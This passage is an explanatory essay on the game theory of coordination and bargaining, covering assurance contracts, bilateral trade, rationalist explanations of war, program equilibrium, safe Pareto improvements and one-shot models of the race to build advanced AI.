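Lizzi and Joanna would do better with fewer messages. If Lizzi's computer sent one message and Joanna's could not reply, Lizzi would be 99% sure that it had arrived. Both could then hunt stag in equilibrium, and they would succeed 99% of the time when there was a stag. Informing both players in the same way also helps. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator tells both players which game they are in, and they can coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding option if messages fail rarely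 enough. But adding players does not remove the difficulty. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a promise that binds only once enough others have made it too. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) illustrates this with a town that must build a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A lower dike is useless. Each resident faces these payoffs.

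| | Others help | Others stay home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help | 900 | −100 |
| Stay home | 950 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but residents stay home for a different reason in each column. If the others help, a resident stays home to free ride. If the others stay home, the resident does too, to avoid wasting effort on a dike that will fail. As Tabarrok points out, even a town of people who would never knowingly free ride could flood if they didn't know this about each other.

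Suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the job. The −100 becomes 0, so nobody risks wasted effort, but staying home while others build still yields 950. If the mayor instead requires every resident to sign, one refusal stops the project, so staying home yields 0 in both columns and everyone signing becomes an equilibrium.

Such a contract can reduce how much the hunters need to trust one another. Suppose that ten hunters will go after the stag only if all ten sign, and otherwise each will catch a hare. The time and trouble of signing reduce a hunter's payoff by 0.01. Signing is worthwhile if there is at least a 1% chance that the other nine will sign, so each of them has to be only 60% likely to do so. Without the contract, each had to be about 97% likely to hunt the stag.

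Pessimism can still be self-fulfilling. If everyone is sure that somebody will refuse to sign, nobody will bother to sign. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use a form of assurance contract in which contributions are returned if a project misses its target. Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) notes that good projects can still fail there because people expect others not to contribute.

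Tabarrok's remedy is to pay the signers if the contract fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) uses the example of a public good worth $100 to each person, who must pay $80 for it. Suppose the contract takes effect only if everyone signs, and signers otherwise get a refund bonus of, say, $5. Someone who signs gains $20 if all the others do and $5 if they don't, while someone who refuses gets nothing either way. Signing is then a dominant strategy, so expecting others to refuse no longer gives anyone a reason to refuse.

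*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which refund bonuses raised the success rate, and offering them only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone. A reader's comment on *alex tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund* gives the published rates as 44% without a bonus and 61% to 67% with one.

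Getting everyone to sign is hard in a large group, because one stubborn or careless person can block the project. A lower threshold removes that veto but brings back free riding, because those who don't sign may benefit without contributing. Property owners face this choice when a project needs many but not all of them to sell, and those who hold out can earn more. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which a refund bonus raised sales by 35% in the second half of the sessions, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often as without it.

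Bonuses work less well if the organizer doesn't know how much people value the project. Tabarrok analyzes a large group whose private valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A profit-maximizing organizer sets the threshold at about half the group, and the contract succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that this kind of uncertainty will usually keep such contracts from raising large sums.

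Finally, some contracts need enforcement even after everyone has signed. Once all ten hunters have signed and expect each other to turn up, none gains by staying away. But if the ten players in the common-pot game sign a similar contract, each can still gain 0.7 by secretly keeping their unit, so someone has to collect the money or punish those who don't pay. A conditional pledge by AI developers to slow down would need much less policing if the race is a stag hunt than if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

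## Why capable agents fail to strike a bargain

The ten hunters who sign a contract all want the same thing. Most agreements must also divide something, such as the gains from a sale or a disputed territory, and the parties may fail to agree even when a range of deals would leave both better off.

### Private information

Coase's neighbours could settle on any payment between $2 and $3 because each knew what the third steer was worth to the other. Suppose instead that a seller owns an object that a buyer wants, and each knows only what it is worth to themselves. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more. The proof assumes that the two values are independent, that each could lie anywhere in some range, and that the ranges overlap. It also assumes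 that either party may refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and that no outsider subsidizes the deal.

The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids, mediation and any other rules because of the revelation principle. For any procedure, a mediator could ask each party for their true value and then play the strategy that party would have used in equilibrium. Neither would gain by lying, because the mediator already plays the best strategy for their true value. So it is enough to show that no procedure in which honesty is an equilibrium is efficient.

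Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, they would trade half the time and together gain an average of 1/3 per trade, for an expected gain of 1/6. But a buyer could pretend to value the object slightly less and get the deal meant for a slightly less eager buyer. To prevent this, each small increase in the buyer's value must raise his expected profit by that increase times his chance of trading. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*, so his expected profit must be at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller's expected profit must also average at least 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the rest.

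Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure blocks every trade worth less than 1/4. If *g* is the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's, the expected gain is

∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g*, from *g* = 1/4 to *g* = 1, which equals 9/64.

That is about 0.141, compared with 0.167 under full efficiency. The two miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but because these are the least valuable, they lose only 16% of the possible gains.

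A simple procedure achieves this result. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of her value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus 1/12.

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
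| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Trade at 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.48 | Trade at about 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 | No trade, 0.2 lost |

In the last row, honest prices would have produced a sale at 0.5. But if the seller were always honest, a buyer with a value of 0.6 would expect a profit of 0.09 from offering 0.6 and 0.12 from offering 0.4, so he would offer less than his true value. Being more intelligent would not help either of them, because the theorem already assumes that both reason perfectly.

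The result depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, agreeing to trade at 2 whenever both are willing captures every worthwhile sale. A fixed price also works if everyone knows that the buyer's value is above some figure and the seller's is below it. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that two parties can trade efficiently if the object is something people want more of as they get richer and private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly. The paper also cites many earlier studies in which trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. The problem is therefore most serious for isolated pairs, such as two states or two leading developers.

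### Private information and war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when fighting is costly. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to war. To explain a war between rational states, one has to explain why they did not agree on such a split.

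One reason is that a state may not know how much war would cost its opponent. Suppose, changing Fearon's figures, that B's cost is equally likely to be $5 or $40, and that A can make one final demand. B would accept as little as $45 if its cost is low and $10 if its cost is high. A could safely demand $55. If it demands $90 instead, it gets $90 when B's cost is high and a war worth $30 when B's cost is low, which averages $60. So A demands $90, and they fight half the time.

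B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would make the same announcement if its cost were high. In a more general version of the game, Fearon proves that if A doesn't choose its demand at random, letting B speak first changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is one of his examples. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed to be stronger than they thought, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

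Fearon, however, doubts that private information about military strength is often decisive. He knows of no clear case in which leaders saw a rival's firmness and concluded that their own side was less likely to win a war, though leaders often revise their views of a rival's willingness to fight.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that private information is a poor explanation for long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve. Private information also doesn't explain Britain's position in 1939 well, because British leaders became less willing to accommodate Hitler as they became surer of what he wanted.

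### Promises about the future

Two sides can also fight when they know everything about each other. Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1 per period for five periods. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.2 and settles ownership permanently. B would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period, but only 0.3 in any later period.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 5 − 0.2 = 3.3. If it waits, it can get at most the whole first-period prize, worth 1. From then on, A can expect 0.7 × 4 − 0.2 = 2.6 from fighting, so it will accept no less. That leaves B with at most 1.4 of the remaining 4, for a total of 2.4.

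| | B gets | A gets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B fights now | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| B waits and gets the most A will later concede | 2.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| They agree on a split and keep to it | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Even if A handed over the whole prize in the first period, it would still owe B 2.5 of the remaining 4. Keeping that promise would leave A with 1.5, but A could get 2.6 by breaking it and fighting. B therefore has no reason to rely on the promise, so it fights, even though both would prefer the split.

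Under Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown, the sides fight if the shift in power is larger than the surplus they would save by staying at peace. In the example, what A can secure by force rises by 1.3, from 1.3 to 2.6, while the surplus is only 0.4, the two sides' combined losses from war.

The speed of a shift in power also matters. If B's chance of winning fell by 0.1 each period, from 0.7 to 0.3, A could credibly offer B as much as 3.6 at the start, which is better for B than fighting. If it fell to 0.3 all at once, A could not credibly offer B enough to make peace better than fighting.

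A may therefore gain by limiting its own strength. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.55, B could get up to 3.4 by waiting, and the two sides could avoid war. A would then keep at least 1.6, compared with 1.3 from fighting. Fearon finds something like this in older European diplomacy, where states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. A state or developer about to make a large advance in AI might have a similar reason to share it, if others could verify that it had done so.

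Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack. He finds this motive in 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war. He doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

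Sometimes a concession itself shifts power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to press for more. Both sides may have wanted to avoid the war that followed.

A first-strike advantage can have the same effect. Suppose attacking first raised a state's chance of winning Fearon's $100 from 50% to 80%. After the cost of fighting, an attack would be worth $60 to whichever state struck first. Each state would need at least $60 to hold back, and $100 isn't enough to give both that much. Repeated dealing doesn't help if the victim of the first strike can't retaliate, as with the single decisive win discussed earlier. Fearon found no leaders reasoning quite this starkly, even in July 1914, and thinks first-strike advantages more often make other disputes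 harder to settle.

Some disputes seem to resist compromise because nobody can divide what is at stake, such as a throne. Powell argues that these too are commitment problems. Two claimants with equal chances of winning a war could toss a coin for the throne and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the toss may go to war anyway.

### Different ideas of a fair deal

Two parties that share all their information and can bind themselves to any agreement still have to agree on which one to make. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges argues that even superintelligent bargainers could fail to do this.

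Two AI systems might have to choose between two joint plans. The first is worth 6 to one system and 2 to the other, and the second is worth 3 to each. A rule that favours the largest total selects the first plan, while a rule that favours equality selects the second. If one system insists on the first rule and the other insists on the second, both get nothing. Neither has made an error, and a more intelligent system would not necessarily give up its rule, because nothing in the game shows which rule is right.

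A system known to reject unfair offers is harder to exploit, even though turning down 2 to get nothing looks foolish in a single case. AI systems might therefore learn this habit by training against other agents, or they might pick it up by imitating people. Torges cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers by Western students were usually between 42% and 48%, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. People raised in different places evidently learn different ideas of an acceptable offer. Most studies find that people cooperate less with players from other cultures than with players from their own, but Torges treats this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers would also explain it.

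The same difficulty can arise with prior beliefs, the probabilities that agents start from before they see any evidence. One system may think its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff. More evidence need not resolve the disagreement, because a system's past behaviour may fit several predictions of what it would do in a crisis that has never happened. In machine learning, different priors could come from the random numbers used to start a training run or from the agents each system trained against.

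The two systems could negotiate over which rule to use, but each rule favours one of them, so this negotiation can fail in the same way. Torges grants that advanced systems might reason their way to a rule both can accept, but sees no guarantee that training will favour such reasoning. Torges shows that bargaining failure is possible but does not estimate how often it would happen. The argument applies most strongly to systems that different developers have trained separately.

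Torges suggests that developers agree early on how to prevent bargaining failures, either by training their systems in compatible ways or by building one system together. Developers today can't easily tell which bargaining rule would favour them later, so they have less to disagree about than their systems might.

### The race to commit first

A bargainer who can't persuade the other side may try to force it to concede. In the game of chicken, a driver can do this by visibly locking the steering wheel, so each driver wants to lock theirs first.

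The danger comes from the delay between making a commitment and seeing the other side's. Suppose two AI systems are dividing a resource, and each can irrevocably instruct its successor to demand 60%. If both do so before either can check on the other, the demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can repair the mistake, however intelligent it is. With the chicken payoffs given earlier, locking is the better choice whenever the chance that the other driver has already locked is below one third. Fast, reliable communication reduces this danger, but being able to commit irrevocably without it makes the danger worse.

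### What cheaper bargaining would change

AI might also help people reach agreements. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that personal AI agents could remove most of the costs that Coase described. (Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) In one example, a family's child has asthma, so their agent asks diesel trucks for a fee to use the street. A delivery company's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route, then either pays or reroutes the truck. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition and name a single price, which would be far too much trouble for the residents to do themselves.

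Even if agents made all this easy, private information would still be an obstacle. *Myerson & Satterthwaite (1983)*, a summary of the theorem on progress.org, notes that critics cite the theorem against Coasean solutions to land assembly, where a project needs many owners to agree. Krier anticipates that some owners would hold out for absurd sums. He proposes that each owner privately state the lowest price they would accept. Software would combine these prices into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same price for everyone, so owners who overstated their minimum would only risk losing the deal.

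That works for most owners, but someone has to set the price. If every owner must be satisfied, the common price can't be below the highest figure any of them states. Suppose the owner with the highest minimum would accept $30,000, and the developer's limit per house is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000. Stating $30,000 brings this owner no gain. Stating $65,000 gives a 35% chance of gaining $35,000, worth $12,250 on average, but prevents a deal whenever the developer's limit is between $30,000 and $65,000. Krier's further suggestion, a regular tax on whatever value an owner claims, would discourage owners from overstating their values, but it would also take more from people who really do value their homes that highly.

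Krier concedes other limits. Courts must still enforce the contracts, and society must decide who starts with which rights. Poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the cash. Crediting the economist Daron Acemoglu, Krier also accepts that rulers can't credibly promise not to exploit their power later, because nobody stands above them to enforce the promise. A has the same problem in the five-period example. Krier hopes that public prices and automated audits would discourage such abuses, which might help against a government that still has to answer to its citizens. He also says that bargaining is not the way to deal with someone who intends to release a pathogen.

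One reader objected that effort is sometimes useful because it reveals something. A job application that took effort used to show that the applicant was interested, but AI now lets people send customized applications by the hundred, which can make it harder to match people with jobs. Krier's proposal rests on argument and imagined cases, so the size of these effects is still unknown.

### Programs that read each other

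Software might provide commitments that courts can't. Suppose each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called the outcome a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma that has the same payoffs as Bill and Rose's cap exchange.

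Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a program that gives away its owner's cap if the other program is identical and keeps it otherwise. Both programs give, and Bill and Rose each get 2. If Bill submits any other program, Rose's program keeps her cap and he gets at most 1. So they cooperate in a single round, without a court or future dealings.

This equilibrium is fragile, because adding a harmless comment to one program makes both keep their caps. Barasz and colleagues proposed a sturdier design in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can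 also prove S.

1. Let S be the statement that both programs give.
2. If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other gives, so both would give and S would be true.
3. The programs' source code is enough to prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. Both programs find the proof and give.

No such proof exists against a program that always keeps its cap, so the proof-seeking program keeps its cap too. The two programs' code no longer has to match exactly, but their designs still have to be compatible. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that different proof-based programs cooperate with each other. But if one of them meets the copy-checking program, both keep their caps.

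In the five-period example, A could credibly promise B the 3.5 if it could hand its later decisions to a program that B could read. B would also need to know that this program was the one running and that A couldn't replace it later. Reading the code wouldn't be enough for today's AI systems, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet prove from those numbers how a system will act in a new situation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) identified only one published work that applied machine learning to program equilibrium, and that work fixed the structure of the programs in advance.

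Readable programs also don't determine which agreement players make. A folk theorem applies, as in repeated games, so programs can sustain many different divisions. The couple choosing between a concert and a match could write programs that enforce either choice, but they would still have to agree on one.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents can make disagreement less harmful without first resolving it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers players who send representatives to play for them. In its example, two countries claim an oil-rich desert and fear a war if both send troops. They could instead tell their representatives not to send troops, but to bargain as if a clash would still mean war. If the representatives follow these instructions, they bargain as they would have anyway, but a clash does less harm. Such an agreement is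 a safe Pareto improvement because it makes nobody worse off, however the original game would have gone.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through a version of the game of chicken. Before the game, the two players agree to treat their choices as tokens and to let the tokens determine what they actually do.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
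| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from a third action, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede voluntarily, but under the agreement the second player concedes unless both dare, and the first gives the second part of the 8. For example, if the first dares and the second swerves, the first gives the second 3, which produces the 5 and 3 in the table.

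If both players dare, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. The agreement keeps some risk of a crash because, if daring became harmless, both players would dare more often and the agreement would change who wins. Instead, it moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so the incentives stay the same. With or without the agreement, a player does better to dare if the chance that the other will dare is below one sixth.

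A player who is confident of winning can therefore accept the agreement. That player would refuse to toss a coin over who swerves, because the toss would average 3 and the player expects 5. The players don't need to agree on who would have won, or even reveal what they think.

The agents need to be able to bind themselves jointly before they play, make payments, and trust that both will treat the new game like the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relaxes one of these requirements. If one agent breaks a commitment, the other can detect it from how the game is played, so neither has to inspect the other's reasoning in advance.

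*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that "renegotiate". If their usual choices would lead to a wasteful outcome such as a crash, the programs switch to a better one, provided both contain compatible instructions for doing so. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation guarantees the players a certain minimum payoff but nothing above it. Beyond that minimum, the players may still disagree about which improvement to make.

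## One-shot models of the AI race

People who argue that nobody can risk slowing down AI development usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If the race were a stag hunt instead, an agreement to be careful would need much less policing. One-shot models, in which each player chooses once without knowing what the others will do, show which facts make the race one game or the other.

### One race, four games

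Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 1, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. A developer that goes fast alone always wins. Disaster is impossible if both are careful, has probability *q*₁ if one goes fast, and has probability *q*₂ if both do. It destroys the prize and costs each developer another 4. This makes it a shared catastrophe, a disaster that harms every player equally, whoever caused it. (The numbers are an illustration added here. They are not estimates and come from no published model.)

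The developers can then expect these payoffs:

- If both are careful, each gets 0.5.
- If only one goes fast, it gets (1 − *q*₁) − 4*q*₁, or 1 − 5*q*₁, and its careful rival gets −4*q*₁.
- If both go fast, each gets 0.5(1 − *q*₂) − 4*q*₂, or 0.5 − 4.5*q*₂.

Depending on the two risks, this can be any of four games.

| Risk if one is fast | Risk if both are fast | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Game |
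| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0.75 | −0.2 | 0.275 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 25% | 0.75 | −0.2 | −0.625 | Chicken |
| 20% | 35% | 0 | −0.8 | −1.075 | Careful is always best |

Against a careful rival, going fast is better if 1 − 5*q*₁ is more than 0.5, which means the risk from one fast developer must be below 10%. Against a fast rival, the choice depends on how much danger a second fast developer adds. In the stag hunt it adds none. A developer whose rival is fast has a 20% chance of losing 4 whatever it does, so the harm cancels out and only the chance of winning the prize affects its choice. Both going fast is therefore an equilibrium, even though each developer expects to lose 0.4 and could have expected to gain 0.5 if both had been careful. This would still be true if the harm were 400 instead of 4, except that the expected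 loss would be larger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same cancellation in a race that unfolds over time.

The harm cancels out only because both developers share it. If a disaster hurt only developers who went fast, a careful developer with a fast rival would get 0 in the second row instead of −0.8, and being careful would always be best.

In the chicken game, it is fairly safe for one developer to race but not for two, and the danger is that neither gives way. In the last row, a second racer adds so much risk that a developer should stay careful even if its rival races.

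The type of game therefore depends on how the risks combine. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, a second racer adds no risk, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 10% and a stag hunt when it is above. If each fast developer instead adds an independent risk, two risks of 20% combine to 36%, and being careful is best whatever the other developer does. With independent risks, the race is a stag hunt only if each risk is between 10% and about 11%.

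### More competitors, more danger?

Formal study of this problem largely begins with *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. If the winner's precautions are 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

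A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if this team wins, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at

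*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full precautions if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, so each takes fewer. All of them would be better off with full precautions, because their chances of winning would stay the same.

With *μ* = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
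| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster, but knowledge of the teams' capabilities increases it, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads by *Δ* and takes precautions *s*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own precautions to *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is therefore worth *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it holds back only if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore takes precautions of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

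Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a larger field makes the winner less likely to be weak. If capability matters a great deal, this can outweigh the extra competition. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about how the number of competitors affects risk. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk for everybody. In this model, the danger is greatest with two competitors, as long as the benefit of winning is no greater than the harm from a catastrophe.

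The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whose recklessness creates the danger. In the older model, a team's recklessness matters only if that team wins, so a team with many rivals can mostly ignore the risk it adds. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player endangers everyone even if somebody else wins. Having more rivals does not reduce the added risk that player bears, but it makes a slightly stronger technology less likely to decide the contest.

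Polborn also finds that in any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they all pick the same level of restriction, and that only the player who values winning most determines which levels are stable. A cautious player gains nothing from being stricter than the rest, because the risk stays the same while its chance of winning falls. For the same reason, everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if a small technical advantage is almost certain to decide the contest, even among players who care far more about surviving than winning.

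*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a later paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so the risk of disaster again rises with the number of firms.

The model also has a critical market size, above which achieving AGI goes from having a positive expected value for a firm to a negative one. Firms race anyway. Dziuda explains, in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

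The earlier illustration shows how this can happen. If the risk is 25% whether one developer goes fast or both do, even the winner expects only 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. Against a fast rival, racing is worth −0.625 and being careful is worth −1, so both race. In the chicken game, racing against a fast rival has the same value, but a developer that holds back reduces the risk to 5% and gets −0.2, so holding back is better. Dziuda's reasoning therefore works only if one firm's withdrawal does little to reduce the danger. That seems plausible for a small firm among many, but much less so for one of two leaders.

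More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The paper draws several policy conclusions from this, including some about consolidation and public investment.

### One condition, two games

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask which game two countries racing to build AGI are playing. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One country builds AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, their chances of being first are equal. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates,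 both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the shared risk.

| | Other stays at baseline | Other accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Subtracting the upper left cell from the lower left gives (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. The first term is what a country gains by outpacing a slower rival. If that gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, the game is a stag hunt, which the RAND report calls a coordination game. In the right-hand column, *c* appears in both cells and cancels, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate always does better by accelerating too.

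Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25 (figures added here). Outpacing the rival is then worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If *c* is 1, accelerating alone yields 7, compared with 6 if both stay at the baseline, so both accelerate and get 5. If *c* is 3, accelerating alone yields only 5, so both can stay at the baseline if each trusts the other to do the same.

Each country must think the probability that the other will stay at the baseline is at least the gain from outpacing the rival divided by *c*. This threshold is 67% when *c* is 3 and 20% when *c* is 10. A larger shared risk therefore makes mutual acceleration easier to avoid, although it always remains an equilibrium.

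The model can't produce the other two games in the illustration, because *c* stays the same when a second country accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. They also mention that coming second might be an advantage, since a follower can learn from the leader. If *B* were larger than *A*, the formulas imply that staying at the baseline would be best whatever the rival did. Other options, such as sabotage, can also change the game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in a one-shot model of the United States and China.

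### The case against calling it a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, argues that the usual description of the race is wrong on the racers' own assumptions. It responds to two writers who consider an agreement hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, so any arms control would be unstable. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence can't work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, but people who fear AGI believe that building an AGI is the same act as "firing" it. Ash added that if a rival secretly built an AGI that obeyed it, retaliation would come too late. He concluded that an agreement makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

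In the post's model, each side chooses whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets *W* and the loser gets −*W*. The winner fails to keep control with probability *q*, and then both sides get −*D*.

If the other side doesn't build, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is below 0, and not building is better, if *q* is above

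*W*/(*W* + *D*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that figure and a stag hunt above it. Ash's 50% is correct only if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How much a country dreads losing doesn't affect the threshold, because only the prize for winning tempts it to break a mutual pause.

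The illustration supports the main point, since its first two rows also change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as the risk rises. But its threshold is lower. If the harm from a disaster is four times the value of the prize, the threshold is 10% in the illustration and 20% in the post. Two careful developers in the illustration still have an even chance of the prize, while developers who pause completely give it up, so pausing is only worthwhile at a higher risk. All else being equal, an agreement to go carefully should be easier to sustain than an agreement not to build at all.

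According to the post, an agreement becomes feasible at its threshold, and the hard part is then verification and assurance. But just above the threshold, each side needs to be almost certain that the other will keep the agreement. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the payoffs imply the following.

| Chance of doom | Confidence needed that the other side won't build |
| --- | --- |
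| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

A risk of 12% therefore makes the race a stag hunt in name, but one that most wary governments would probably lose.

The post also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, because it can defeat or prevent any other. As in the RAND model, a second builder then adds no danger, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. In a reply to a reader, the author accepts that if a losing side's AI could also cause doom, mutual pausing might be the only equilibrium over a range of high risks. That case corresponds to the last row of the illustration. The post's title overstates the result, since the model does produce a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low enough, as the post says.

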